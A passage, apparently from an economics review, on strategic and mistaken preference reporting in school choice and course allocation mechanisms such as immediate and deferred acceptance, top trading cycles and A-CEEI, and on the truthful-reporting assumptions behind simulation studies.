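Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, support this argument with a model in which some students always report truthfully and others play a best response. The equilibrium assignment is one that would be stable if the truthful students had lost their priority to the strategic ones. Dan, who outranked everyone at North, lost his seat this way. Strategic students do at least as well in the best equilibrium of the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance, so they have a reason to defend that mechanism.

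The result does not hold in every market. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, found that many honest students prefer the Boston mechanism and many strategic students prefer deferred acceptance in large random markets with coarse priorities, where many students tie and a lottery separates them. Gonczarowski, Yin and Zhang (2024), in *Multi-District School Choice*, found that strategic students may also prefer deferred acceptance when some families can choose between two school districts, although they concede that this might be rare.

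Haluk Ergin and Tayfun Sönmez proved in 2006 that if every student is strategic and knows everyone's preferences and priorities, the equilibrium outcomes of immediate acceptance are exactly the stable assignments. An equilibrium outcome must be stable because a student with justified envy of someone at a school could have got in by ranking that school first. Deferred acceptance gives each student the best place she could have in any stable assignment, so no student does better in these equilibria than under deferred acceptance.

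Families may never reach such an equilibrium. In *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024), students repeatedly choose the best reply to the schools' latest admission cutoffs. If they start optimistic about their chances, they settle on the same assignment as deferred acceptance. If they start pessimistic, they may cycle forever among assignments that are worse for students. A simulation that models strategic families by repeating best replies may therefore never settle on an assignment.

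### Intensity of preference

The case for immediate acceptance is that it takes account of how much students want a school, which a ranking can't show. Che and colleagues illustrate this with three students who have no priority at any school and who all rank three one-seat schools in the order A, B, C. Students 1 and 2 value A, B and C at 4, 1 and 0, while student 3 values them at 3, 2 and 0.

Under deferred acceptance, all three students report truthfully, and each has a one-third chance of each school, for an expected value of 5/3. Under immediate acceptance, student 3 does better to rank B first. Nobody else does, so she is certain to get it, which is worth 2 to her. Students 1 and 2 then each have an even chance of A or C, also worth 2. All three gain because student 3 gives up her chance at A, which the others value more than she does.

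Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda proved a general version in 2011. They assumed that all students rank the schools in the same order, that there are no priorities, and that students with the same values use the same strategy. Under these assumptions, every student's expected utility in any equilibrium of immediate acceptance is at least as high as under deferred acceptance. A student could pick a type at random, in proportion to how common it is among students, and use that type's strategy. Her chance at each school would then be its seats divided by the number of students, as under deferred acceptance. Her equilibrium strategy must do at least as well as this one.

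The condition that everyone has the same ranking matters. In the example with 60 and 40 percent, suppose that all the students who prefer A value B at 0.9. About one in eight of them then misreports by ranking B first, which leaves 52.6 percent of all students ranking A first. The chance of a seat is then 63.3 percent at A and 70.4 percent at B, so students who prefer A expect 0.633 whichever of the two they rank first. This is less than the 0.656 they would get under deferred acceptance, while students who prefer B gain.

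Students with a good outside option can also distort the result. If student 3 had a place at a private school worth slightly more than 1.5 to her, she could risk trying for A, and would sometimes get it instead of a student who valued it more.

The welfare gains also depend on families finding the equilibrium, which the proxies in Azevedo and Budish's construction theorem would do for them. The theorem applies to the one-round Boston mechanism because its equilibrium admission chances are unique and change smoothly with students' preferences. When a school gets harder to enter, some students apply elsewhere instead, so only one set of admission chances is consistent with the applications it leads to. The resulting mechanism closely resembles a Hylland–Zeckhauser pseudomarket, with admission chances acting as prices.

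A less radical proposal, choice-augmented deferred acceptance, asks each student to rank the schools and name one "target" school, where she is favoured in tie-breaking. Ranking the schools truthfully remains the best strategy, so a simulation has to model strategic behaviour only in the choice of target. In the example with three students, students 1 and 2 would target A, student 3 would target B, and each would again have an expected utility of 2.

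### Capped lists

Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof only if students can list every school they would accept, but most systems limit how many they can list. According to *Credibility in school choice* (2026), Chicago's high school applicants may apply to up to twenty programmes, London's pupils to six schools, and applicants in Beijing's 2025 college admissions could make thirty choices.

A cap on list length matters to a student who finds more schools acceptable than she can list. In the example with schools A, B and C, a limit of one school makes deferred acceptance identical to immediate acceptance, because nobody can list a second choice. Listing B instead of A again raises the student's expected value from 0.56 to 0.75. With a limit of two schools, she can list both A and B and has no reason to lie.

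*Reforms meet fairness concerns in school and college admissions* (2020) explains that when the number of schools a student can list is capped, she gains by replacing a school she can't get into with an acceptable one that she had left off. She should still rank the schools she lists in her true order of preference, because deferred acceptance is strategy-proof when only those schools are considered. A simulation can therefore assume that students rank their listed schools truthfully, but it needs a model of which schools they list.

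Several places have replaced capped immediate acceptance with a capped version of a strategy-proof mechanism. England banned Boston-type mechanisms in 2007, and many local authorities switched to deferred acceptance, often with the same limit on choices. *Singleton-Attainability and Transparent Access in Matching* (2026) reports that Chicago's selective high schools replaced a four-choice Boston mechanism with a four-choice serial dictatorship in 2009, then raised the limit to six in 2010. Switching to deferred acceptance and allowing longer lists both make a system less manipulable, in the sense that whenever some student could gain by lying under the new rules, some student could also have gained by lying under the old ones.

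### Inefficiency and top trading cycles

Requiring stability can leave students worse off. Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one seat each. Eve likes Y best, Frank and Grace like X best, and all three like Z least. X gives priority to Eve, then Grace, then Frank. Y gives priority to Frank, then Eve, then Grace.

Under deferred acceptance, Frank and Grace apply to X, which rejects Frank. Frank then applies to Y and displaces Eve, who applies to X and displaces Grace. Grace applies to Y, is rejected, and ends up at Z. Eve now has X and Frank has Y. Both would like to swap, but Grace could then object that she has priority over Frank at X. Grace's application to X did not help her, but it kept Eve and Frank from their first choices.

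Ortega (2026) reports in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance* that deferred acceptance is inefficient with high probability in random markets. Immediate acceptance is always efficient if students report truthfully, which is part of its appeal.

No strategy-proof mechanism can make some students better off than deferred acceptance does without making others worse off. Suppose one did, and gave Frank X, which he prefers to his place under deferred acceptance. If Frank were instead willing to accept only X, deferred acceptance would leave him without a place, since otherwise he could have got X by ranking only X in the original case. A mechanism that improves on deferred acceptance always places the same students, so it would leave him out too. He could then get X by submitting his original ranking, so the mechanism is not strategy-proof. Efficiency-adjusted deferred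 acceptance, which recovers some of the beneficial swaps that deferred acceptance prevents, is therefore not strategy-proof.

Top trading cycles drops stability instead. Each student points to her favourite school, and each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority there. Some of these arrows always form a loop. Every student in a loop gets a seat at the school she points to and leaves, and the process repeats with the remaining students and seats. In the example, Eve points to Y, Y to Frank, Frank to X and X to Eve, so Eve and Frank both get their favourites and Grace gets Z.

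Top trading cycles is efficient and strategy-proof in markets of any size. Once a chain of arrows leads from a school to a student, nobody in the chain can leave before she does. The school therefore stays available to her, and she loses nothing by pointing first to schools she prefers. A Boston task force initially recommended the mechanism, but Payzant objected that families should not be able to trade away priorities such as the one for siblings. New Orleans used it for a year before switching to deferred acceptance.

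### Probabilistic serial

Probabilistic serial, in which students accumulate shares of their favourite remaining object at equal speed, is SP-L but not strategy-proof. It is envy-free because at every moment each student is collecting the object she likes best among those left, so she never prefers what another student is collecting. By Azevedo and Budish's theorem, this envy-freeness implies that the mechanism is SP-L.

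A student can gain by lying, as in this example with four students and four one-seat schools. Two students like A best and two like B best. One of the students who prefer A values it at 1, B at 0.9 and the other schools at 0. If she is truthful, A and B both run out halfway through, and she has a 1/2 chance of A, worth 0.5. If she instead ranks B first, three students share B, which runs out a third of the way through and leaves her with a 1/3 chance of it. She then joins the one student who has been collecting A and gets a 1/3 chance of A too, provided the two students who like B best move on to another school. Her chances are worth about 0.63 in total.

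She gains because her absence makes A's seats last longer. With five times as many students and seats, she gains nothing by lying, and in larger markets lying leaves her worse off.

### Students who take several courses

The incentive result for deferred acceptance depends on each student taking only one place. Romero-Medina and Triossi (2024) point out in *Strategic priority-based course allocation* that no stable mechanism is strategy-proof when students take several courses. A market from their later paper shows why. Helen has room for two courses and prefers course 2 to course 1. Ivan has room for one and prefers course 1 to course 2. Each course has one seat. Course 1 gives priority to Helen, and course 2 gives priority to Ivan.

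If both are truthful, Helen applies to both courses and Ivan applies to course 1, which rejects him. He then applies to course 2 and displaces her, so she gets only course 1. If Helen leaves course 1 off her list, Ivan takes it and doesn't apply to course 2, so she gets course 2, which she prefers to course 1. Each pair of reports allows only one stable assignment, so Helen would gain from this misreport under every stable mechanism.

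Helen's lie works because her rival takes the seat she gives up, which becomes unlikely in a large class. Suppose that preferences are responsive and one lottery number per student breaks all ties. If a student envied someone with the same priorities and a worse number, she would want at least one of that student's courses and have the better claim to it, which is impossible in a stable assignment. Deferred acceptance for courses is therefore EF-TB within each priority group, which makes it SP-L.

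Immediate acceptance for courses is much harsher on students who report truthfully. In the version that Romero-Medina and Triossi study, each student first applies to her favourite set of courses. If she gets any of them, she makes no further applications, so a student who asks for five popular courses and gets one ends up with only that course. The political science department at Aarhus University in Denmark uses a related procedure with a second registration round for students who missed courses.

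Romero-Medina and Triossi prove that the Nash equilibria of this mechanism produce exactly the stable assignments. They propose a variant, conditional acceptance, in which a student with a provisional seat can't claim more courses but can lose the seat to someone with higher priority. The variant reaches the stable assignments under a wider range of course priorities, including a requirement that a class have an even number of students. They also suggest repeating the mechanism to fill leftover seats, because a student who misjudges her chances can otherwise end up with very little.

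*Simple Strategies in Multi-unit Assignment Problems* (Romero-Medina and Triossi, 2025) shows that under immediate acceptance, a student can do at least as well by dropping some courses from her list and keeping the rest in their true order as she can with any other false report. In the two-student market, Helen gets both courses and Ivan gets nothing if everyone is truthful, but Ivan gets course 2 if he drops course 1. Cutting courses only from the bottom of the list never helps, because an unplaced student loses nothing by having more choices left.

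Romero-Medina and Triossi conclude that systems based on immediate acceptance are more transparent and predictable than people had believed. This is true for a researcher computing best responses, who has to check only 1,023 possible lists for a student who would accept ten courses, instead of 3.6 million ways of ordering all ten. It is less true for the student, who still has to know which courses will reject her before she can decide which to drop from her list.

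## Misreporting where truth is the best strategy

Many students submit false reports even under a strategy-proof mechanism, where, unlike under immediate acceptance, they have no good reason to. Some misunderstand or distrust the rules. Some leave out choices they think are hopeless, which may not hurt them. Others want to be truthful but can't describe their preferences accurately, which gets harder as the number of possible schedules grows. A simulation that assumes truthful reports misrepresents all these students, but the error matters much more in some cases than in others.

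### Medical students

The National Resident Matching Program assigns graduating American medical students to hospital residencies. Since 1998 it has used a form of deferred acceptance in which students apply to hospitals. Adjustments for special cases such as married couples mean that it isn't exactly strategy-proof. But in simulations cited in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones 2016), at most nine of the 20,000 or more students each year could have gained by misreporting. The program advises students on its website that ranking truthfully is best for them.

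Rees-Jones surveyed students at 23 medical schools in 2012, after they submitted their rankings but before they learned their results. Of 561 students, 17 percent said their list did not exactly match their true preferences. Only 5 percent said they ranked strategically, and two students admitted to a mistake. The remaining 11 percent gave other reasons, often a partner, family or location. Many of them may have taken "preferences" to mean their opinion of the programs alone, in which case their lists were truthful in the economist's sense.

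Students who have yet to enter the match seem more confused. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020), in *Misunderstanding the Match*, surveyed third-year students at one Midwestern medical school. Of the 140 who replied, 88 said their perceived competitiveness would influence their ranking at least moderately, though under deferred acceptance it should have no influence.

Surveys depend on students' own accounts. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, instead gave 1,714 students from 25 medical schools a small matching task, shortly after they had submitted their real lists for 2017. Fifty students competed for places at five imaginary programs with ten places each, with the other applicants and the programs simulated. A place at the best program paid a 50-dollar gift card, the others paid 25, 15, 10 and 7.50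 dollars, and a student without a place got 5 dollars. Every student had some chance at every program, so the best strategy was always to list all five in order of payment.

Of the 1,714 students, 23.3 percent misreported their preferences. About two thirds of these ranked all five programs in the wrong order, and most of the rest left programs out. Students who misreported earned 18.20 dollars on average, against 22.80 for those who ranked correctly. Part of the gap reflects test scores, which the researchers assigned at random and the programs took into account. Students with low scores earned less and also misreported more often (28.6 percent in the second-lowest tenth, against 14.0 percent in the second-highest). But the gap remained among students with similar scores, and it was widest among those with high scores, who had the most to lose by misreporting.

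Misunderstanding is a likelier cause of this than distrust of the organisers, which can't explain much because 97.3 percent of the students trusted the program to run the algorithm honestly. Students who scored higher on a test of logical reasoning were more often truthful. Those who said they had misreported in the real match also misreported more often in the experiment (33.0 percent, against 22.6 percent of the others).

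A student might also put an attainable program first to avoid disappointment, which would be a preference, not a mistake. To test this, before the students ranked the programs, the researchers asked a random half of them where they expected to match. The question made no difference, although it is a fairly weak test of such feelings.

### Applicants who turn down funding

In university admissions in Israel and Hungary, some misreports are visible in the submitted lists. Applicants can list the same program separately with and without funding, and nobody has a good reason to prefer it without.

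Graduate programs in psychology in Israel adopted a strategy-proof version of deferred acceptance in 2014. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined applicants' rankings from 2014 and 2015 in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*. They found 704 lists that included an unfunded place at a program that also offered funded ones. In 137 of these, or 19.5 percent, the applicant left out the funded place or ranked it below the unfunded one. Funding came with no obligations and was a mark of ability, and the organisers had told applicants in many ways that truthful ranking was best.

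The method detects only one kind of false report, so the true rate among these applicants is probably higher. The published version, *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, reports surveys that suggest other kinds too. But the 137 lists are only about 7 percent of all lists submitted, because most applicants never faced this choice.

About 100,000 people apply for bachelor's degrees in Hungary each year, and the country has used student-proposing deferred acceptance since 2008. The basic application fee covers up to three programs, each with and without a tuition waiver, so asking for the waiver costs nothing extra. Listing more programs does cost extra, so applicants may have to think strategically about which to include, but they never gain by ranking a program without a waiver above the same program with one. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) found in *Dominated Choices in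 a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* that 11 percent of applicants passed up a free chance at a waiver.

### Choices that seem out of reach

A student loses nothing by leaving out a place she has no chance of getting, and many of these applicants seem to have been in roughly that position. In Israel, applicants whom no program found acceptable were twice as likely as others to rank the funded place wrongly. In Hungary, only 12.3 to 18.7 percent of the mistakes lost the applicant the waiver, and in the other cases the applicant would not have got it anyway.

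Applicants also make this mistake more often when it is less likely to hurt them. In 2012 the Hungarian government sharply cut the number of waivers in business and economics, law, and the social sciences, but not in most other fields. *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2017) estimates that the cut raised the rate of mistakes among final-year school pupils by 19 percentage points, from a base of 6 percent. Their later study, *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* (2024), confirmed with two methods that applicants make more of these mistakes when waivers become harder to get.

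But an applicant can be wrong about what is out of reach. Hungarian pupils submit their lists in February and take their final exams in May and June. In July they may reorder their lists or drop entries, but they can't add any. A pupil who leaves out the waiver in February because her chances look poor can't add it if she does better than expected on her exams.

The 2023 study estimates that the mistakes that did matter cost 6,600 dollars on average, in a country where output per person was 10,300 dollars in 2013. The average over all mistakes, including the harmless ones, is roughly 800 to 1,200 dollars. The 2017 version of the study put that average at 114 to 365 dollars. Both versions found about the same number of mistakes, so the cost is much less certain than the frequency.

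When an applicant mistakenly fails to claim a waiver, it goes to someone else. In Hungary, this moved waivers from richer to poorer students. It also increased the number of people who went to college, because many poorer applicants list only places with a waiver.

Under deferred acceptance, leaving a school off a list can change other students' places even when it doesn't change the student's own. In the earlier example with three one-seat schools, if Grace leaves X off her list, she still gets Z, but Eve and Frank both get their first choices. A simulation of deferred acceptance, unlike one of random serial dictatorship, therefore can't safely ignore such omissions, although a single omission would seldom have much effect in a large district.

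### Obvious strategy-proofness

The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard than strategy-proofness in 2017, to explain why people find truth-telling easier under some mechanisms than under others. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at the first point where being truthful and any alternative strategy differ,

$$\min u(\text{truth}) \;\ge\; \max u(\text{alternative}).$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over everything the other participants might do from that point on, so the worst result of being truthful must be at least as good as the best result of the alternative.

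Suppose each student gets one course, and a student values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 2. In live registration, she sees on her turn that all three courses have seats. Taking A gets her 10 and any other choice gets her at most 6, so A is obviously best. Now suppose the registrar runs the same serial dictatorship on rankings submitted in advance. If she ranks truthfully, she gets 2 when A and B are both full on her turn. If she puts B first, she gets 6 when B is open, so the worst result of ranking truthfully is now below the best result of misreporting. Ranking truthfully is still her best strategy, but to see this she has to compare the two rankings under each possible set of open courses.

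Li compared both kinds of procedure in the laboratory and found that subjects used the best strategy significantly more often when it was obvious. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the data from the treatment in which subjects submitted rankings and found that nearly 30 percent of the rankings were false. Each subject had received a strong hint about her place in the order before ranking, and the same person was about three times as likely to misreport with the worst hint as with the best. The average loss among those who misreported was about a third of average earnings.

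A university that uses random serial dictatorship can make it obvious that choosing truthfully is the best strategy by having students register live, in turn. School districts that want stable assignments can't do the same, because no stable matching mechanism is obviously strategy-proof, as Rees-Jones and Skowronek note. Under deferred acceptance, truthful reporting depends on families understanding why it is their best strategy or trusting someone who does.

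### More truth under a mechanism that is not strategy-proof

In one experiment, participants reported more truthfully under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which isn't strategy-proof, than under deferred acceptance. The adjusted mechanism removes applications like Grace's to school X, which don't help the applicant but keep other students out of places they prefer. It runs deferred acceptance, deletes such an application if the student has agreed to waive her priority, and repeats until no such applications remain. Waiving never changes the student's own place.

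Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten (2022), in *School Choice with Consent*, ran the experiment online with 500 participants. In each of 20 rounds, groups of five competed for five schools with one seat each. Participants earned 25 points for a seat at their favourite school and 3 for their least favourite, and they knew everyone's preferences and priorities. Nobody told them whether truthful ranking was best. Some used ordinary deferred acceptance. The others used one of three versions of the adjusted mechanism, in which the waiver applied only if participants agreed to it, applied unless they objected, or applied regardless.

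| Mechanism | Truthful rankings | Efficient assignments | Stable assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 43.88% | 6.04% | 73.54% |
| Adjusted, participants may agree | 70.93% | 43.93% | 77.14% |
| Adjusted, participants may object | 68.17% | 54.79% | 81.46% |
| Adjusted, automatic waiver | 62.20% | 80.42% | 67.92% |

The stable column counts the outcomes that theory predicts when participants are truthful, under deferred acceptance or one of its adjusted versions. Across the three adjusted versions, 67.03 percent of rankings were truthful.

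Cerrone and colleagues suggest that participants may have reported truthfully because they found the adjusted mechanism too complicated to manipulate, or because they saw that it was designed to help them. The participants who gained most from it were the most truthful. But the experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations, and neither explains why participants were less truthful when the waiver was automatic, although the incentives to misreport were the same.

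Cerrone and colleagues conclude that strategy-proofness may matter much less than economists think. But the truth-telling rate of 43.88 percent under deferred acceptance counts every departure from the exact preference order as a lie, which makes behaviour look worse than its results. If participants had been truthful independently of one another at that rate, all five members of a group would have been truthful in only 1.6 percent of cases. Yet 73.54 percent of the assignments were stable, so most of the false rankings can't have changed the outcome. Participants who kept the same preferences for 20 rounds and knew all the priorities could learn which schools were out of reach and stop caring where they ranked them.

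The finding also comes from a single set of preferences and priorities. But low truthfulness under deferred acceptance isn't unusual. Freer and colleagues note that experiments have found widespread misreporting even under strategy-proof mechanisms.

### Advice and explanations

Advice can make participants much more truthful under deferred acceptance. In a laboratory experiment, Hermstrüwer (2019), *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, told one group the rules of the mechanism, another only which strategy was best, and a third both. Participants who learned only the rules were no more truthful under deferred acceptance than under the Boston mechanism, and only about 30 percent of the assignments under deferred acceptance were stable. Participants who learned only which strategy was best were much more truthful, and all of their assignments were stable. When participants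 learned both, 87.5 percent of assignments were stable.

The 30 percent is also evidence that false rankings aren't always harmless. They often changed the assignment in Hermstrüwer's experiment but usually didn't in that of Cerrone and colleagues, so a researcher can't assume that mistakes that are harmless in one market will be harmless in another.

Advice did not help under the Boston mechanism. Participants were told the best strategy for their own position, which was to leave out or demote a particular school, but they didn't use it more often. It may be easier to persuade people to be honest than to give up a school they like.

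Explaining how a mechanism works can even make participants less truthful. Hermstrüwer cites experiments on top trading cycles in which correct advice made participants more truthful and wrong advice made them less truthful. In another experiment, describing strategy-proofness raised truthfulness, while describing the algorithm lowered it.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, found that many participants learned to calculate the outcome of deferred acceptance correctly without understanding why the truth was best. A "menu" description conveyed this much better. It tells a student that the other students' rankings and the schools' priorities determine which schools she can get, and that she will receive the one she ranked highest among them. Her own ranking can't change the menu, so she does best by ranking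 truthfully.

On average, the description only slightly changed what participants did. But those whose understanding passed a certain level reported truthfully at very high rates. The problem is therefore getting people to that level, which a short text doesn't do for most of them.

People also have to believe the advice. Shorrer and Sóvágó quote a 2015 report on school choice in Denver and New Orleans, where officials had told parents to list schools in their true order. Many parents had heard this advice, but few trusted it. In the residency experiment, students who had received advice from the program's website were 12 percentage points more likely to rank truthfully, or 10 points after adjusting for other differences. Advice from other students made no difference after the same adjustment. Students who read official websites may be more careful in other ways too, so the advice may not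 account for all of the 10 points.

Changing the rules can also affect how truthfully students report. In *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), an experiment with 1,022 participants, the chance to appeal raised truthful ranking under immediate acceptance by about 11 percentage points. A student who can appeal presumably has less to fear from an ambitious first choice. Because appeals change the incentives, this result is weak evidence about students who misreport when they have nothing to gain.

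### Preferences that are hard to describe

In most of these experiments, researchers assign participants their preferences, and participants only have to report them. Such experiments don't test whether business students can express their preferences over thousands of possible schedules as numbers. Budish and Kessler designed an experiment to test this, using students' real preferences over real courses.

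The subjects were 132 Wharton MBA students, in eight sessions held in late 2011. Each session offered 25 course sections from the coming semester, with three to five seats in each. The students imagined that it was their last term and built one schedule with a shortened version of Wharton's points auction and another with A-CEEI. Half the sessions started with the auction and half with A-CEEI.

For A-CEEI, students had ten minutes to score courses from 1 to 100 and could add or subtract points for pairs of courses. A tool showed them the ten schedules that their current scores ranked highest. The instructions told them that they only had to report their true values and didn't need to think about prices or other students. The experiment therefore tested how accurately they could report their values, not whether they could work out that honesty was best.

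The students then saw up to 19 pairs of schedules and said which of each pair they preferred, and whether slightly, clearly or strongly. Budish and Kessler treated these choices as the students' true preferences, reasoning that choosing between two schedules is much easier than scoring 25 courses. Some pairs consisted of the schedules that a student had received under the two mechanisms. Others paired her schedule with a classmate's, to measure envy, or with one she would have received with a larger or smaller budget.

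The scores matched the students' choices in 84.41 percent of 1,661 comparisons, and in 92.11 percent of those where the student strongly preferred one schedule. But three quarters of the students contradicted their own scores at least once. Most contradictions were small, with a median gap of 38 points, about a third of the value of a course the student liked very much. Contradictions of more than 100 points occurred in only 2.41 percent of all comparisons.

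Some of the contradictions may come from the choices rather than the scores. The 115 students who had received different schedules from the two mechanisms compared the two schedules at the beginning and again at the end, and 17 changed their answer. Some of the 17 may have been indifferent, since they had no way to say that they liked both equally.

Students found it harder to say how much they liked courses than which ones they liked better. When a student's ranking of courses didn't settle which of two schedules was better, and the comparison depended on her exact scores, the scores were 21 percentage points more likely to contradict her choice. Students rarely used the option to adjust the value of pairs of courses, and the median student never did. They also couldn't express some wishes on the form, such as having a class every day from Monday to Thursday. Contradictions were somewhat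 more common when the schedule with the lower score had a convenient timetable of this kind, although the evidence is weak.

Errors of this size made a large difference to how much better A-CEEI looked than the auction.

| How the students' preferences were measured | Preferred A-CEEI schedule | Preferred auction schedule | No clear preference | Same schedule from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice between the two schedules | 56 | 42 | 17 | 17 |
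| Scores reported to A-CEEI | 79 | 35 | 1 | 17 |

By direct choice, A-CEEI led the auction by 14 students, which was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level, though it won six of the eight sessions and tied the other two. By reported scores, it led by 44 students. A-CEEI's lead on envy was also larger by reported scores. By direct choice, 40 students envied fewer classmates under A-CEEI and 23 envied fewer under the auction, while by reported scores the figures were 35 and 4.

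The experiment had no real stakes because Wharton wouldn't let the laboratory schedules count. Budish and Kessler argue that this biases the results against A-CEEI, since students who didn't try would report carelessly and then choose between schedules almost at random, which lowers the measured accuracy and hides any difference between the mechanisms. Students who disliked the real auction might also have used it badly on purpose, but the subjects rated it about as highly as Wharton students in general did. Budish's stake in Cognomos, the company that sells the software, dates from 2017, six years after the experiment but before he and Kessler revised the paper in 2020.

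In practice the errors could be smaller or larger than in the laboratory. Wharton gave its students much more training, especially in how to score courses, and let them see many more than ten of their top-ranked schedules. But Wharton's catalogue is much longer, allowing possibly hundreds of millions of schedules in a semester instead of about 50,000.

The gap between the two rows of the table matters for simulations. A-CEEI gives each student the affordable schedule with the highest score, so it tends to pick schedules that the student has scored too generously. Judged by the same scores, the result looks better than the student thinks it is. A simulation has the same bias if it takes students' reported scores as their true preferences and uses them both to run A-CEEI and to judge it. In Budish and Kessler's data, this bias tripled A-CEEI's measured lead over the auction.

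## Truthful reporting in simulation studies

Running a mechanism on students' scores and then judging it by the same scores is only one of the ways in which a simulation can trust reports too much. A simulation needs data on what students want, a rule for what each simulated student submits, and a measure of how well each schedule suits her. A researcher who "assumes truthful reporting" may therefore be assuming any of three things:

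- The preference data are truthful, so the survey answers, rankings or enrolments behind the simulation show what students really wanted.
- The simulated students report truthfully to every mechanism in the comparison, and none of them tries to gain by misreporting.
- They report without mistakes, so a student who means to be honest describes her preferences exactly.

Truthful data, honest play and accurate reporting are separate assumptions, and any of them can hold while the others fail. The Harvard survey gave good data on preferences, but the same students did not report truthfully to the draft. Lists that families submitted under the Boston mechanism remain distorted even if a researcher feeds them into a strategy-proof mechanism. A Wharton student with no reason to misreport can still give a course the wrong score. A researcher has to know how the data were collected to defend them,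 and needs a theorem or a search for profitable misreports to defend honest play. Only experiments or surveys can show how accurately students report.

### What four studies assumed

Bissias and colleagues have a good defence of their University of Massachusetts data, because the survey answers affected nobody's schedule. They surveyed computer science students in May 2024, shortly after the students had entered their fall course preferences on the university's own system, and gave respondents a ten-dollar gift card. The weakness is that the sample underrepresents seniors. Of 2,308 students, 700 gave usable responses, including about half of the first-years but only a fifth of the seniors.

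The researchers then turned each student's ratings into a list of courses she approved of, usually her ten highest-rated and any that tied with the tenth. They valued a schedule by the number of approved courses in it. Under this measure, serial dictatorship is strategy-proof, and so is Yankee Swap, the mechanism that did best in the study. In Yankee Swap, the student who holds the fewest approved courses picks next. If every course she wants is full, she can take a classmate's seat, as long as the classmate can replace it with another approved course, directly or through a chain of such swaps.

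The proof that Yankee Swap is strategy-proof assumes that students like all their approved courses equally. Suppose courses A and B have one seat each, and Ann and Bob each want one course. Ann approves both but likes A better, while Bob approves only A. Ann picks first and gets A. Bob then takes A from her, because she can move to B. If Ann had approved only A, she would have kept it. The survey respondents had rated courses on an eight-point scale, and many liked some approved courses better than others. The simulation converted their ratings to approvals, which removed this reason to lie, but real students would still have it.

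The study also ran Round Robin, a draft with a fixed order of students, on the same truthful approvals. Students can sometimes gain by misreporting in such a draft, even when they report only which courses they approve. Suppose a student approves history, logic and statistics. History and statistics meet at the same time, logic fills early, and statistics never fills. If the computer works through her list alphabetically, it gives her history first. By her next turn logic is full and statistics clashes with history, so she ends up with one course. If she had left out history, she would have got the other two. In the full-size simulations, about 110 students got no approved course under serial dictatorship, about 40 under Round Robin and none under Yankee Swap. The Round Robin figure assumes that no student misreports in this way.

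Kornbluth and Kushnir had no survey, so they had to infer preferences from one term's enrolments. They assumed that student $s$, in college $a$ and year $y$, values course $c$, offered by college $a'$, at

$$u_{sc} = \theta_{ay} + \gamma_{aa'} + z_c + \varepsilon_{sc}.$$

Here $\theta_{ay}$ captures how many courses such students tend to take, $\gamma_{aa'}$ how much students in one college like courses from another, $z_c$ the general appeal of the course, and $\varepsilon_{sc}$ the student's own random taste. The value of a schedule is the sum of the values of its courses. The researchers simulated registration with different values of the 819 unknown parameters until the results resembled the real enrolments. This method is reasonable because the university ran something close to a serial dictatorship, in which students in turn choose the best of what is left.

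For full courses, where enrolment understates demand, the researchers used how quickly the seats filled. They also found that departments had relaxed some seat reservations during registration, and they lowered the recorded reservations in 170 of the 756 courses to reflect this.

They defend truthful reporting more explicitly than the other three studies do. They assume that students report truthfully because every mechanism they compare is either strategy-proof or strategy-proof in the large. Deferred acceptance isn't strategy-proof when students take several courses, so there they rely on Azevedo and Budish's large-market result. Leaving manipulable mechanisms out of a comparison is a simple way to make the assumption consistent, though the doubts about small priority groups remain.

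The simulated students also make no mistakes, which probably favours the pseudo-market with priorities over serial dictatorship. In live registration, a student only has to choose among the open courses. In the pseudo-market, she has to describe her preferences well enough for a computer to choose for her. Among second-years, 24.1 percent preferred their pseudo-market schedule, 16.7 percent preferred their serial dictatorship schedule, and the rest were indifferent. In Budish and Kessler's experiment, reporting errors tripled the measured lead of A-CEEI over the auction. If they had a similar effect here, much of the seven-point difference could disappear.

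*Assigning Course Schedules* simulates first-come, first-served registration at the Technical University of Munich because the university couldn't run two mechanisms on the same students at once. The simulation uses preferences collected for a bundled version of probabilistic serial and models first-come, first-served as a serial dictatorship with many random orders. The data cover 1,415 students in the summer term of 2017 and 1,736 in the following winter.

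Truthful reporting is easy to justify in the simulated dictatorship, but it is harder to justify treating the data as students' true preferences. The bundled mechanism is only weakly strategy-proof, so no lie gives a student a lottery that is better for her whatever her utilities are, but a lie could still help a student with particular utilities. Students also didn't rank the packages of tutorial groups one by one. They entered a few preferences about days, times and breaks, and software ranked all the packages, which students could then adjust. The rankings are therefore partly inferred from those few preferences. The simulation also draws the order of students at random, so it leaves out the race to log on first.

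The same department uses deferred acceptance to place about 1,500 students a semester in seminars and practical courses. Each student needs only one place there, so the submitted lists make better data. Franz Diebold, Martin Bichler and co-authors, who wrote about this system in 2014, also analysed the efficiency-adjusted version of deferred acceptance. Bissias and colleagues point out that this version is not strategy-proof, so even if students report honestly under ordinary deferred acceptance, they might submit different lists under the adjusted version.

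Soumalias and colleagues dropped the assumption that students make no mistakes when they enter scores into Course Match. The mechanism receives only these scores, but the researchers know the simulated students' true preferences and use them to judge the schedules. They could therefore measure how much extra questions help, which a simulation with perfect reports would have put at zero. The simulated students still do not misreport on purpose, which is reasonable for a mechanism based on A-CEEI in a large school.

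### How large the error can be

In the Harvard data, assuming that students report truthfully to the draft, a manipulable mechanism, more than doubles the draft's advantage over truthful random serial dictatorship in the share of students who get their favourite course. In Budish and Cantillon's published figures, that share is 14.3 percentage points higher under the draft with the rankings students actually submitted, and 33.2 points higher if they report truthfully.

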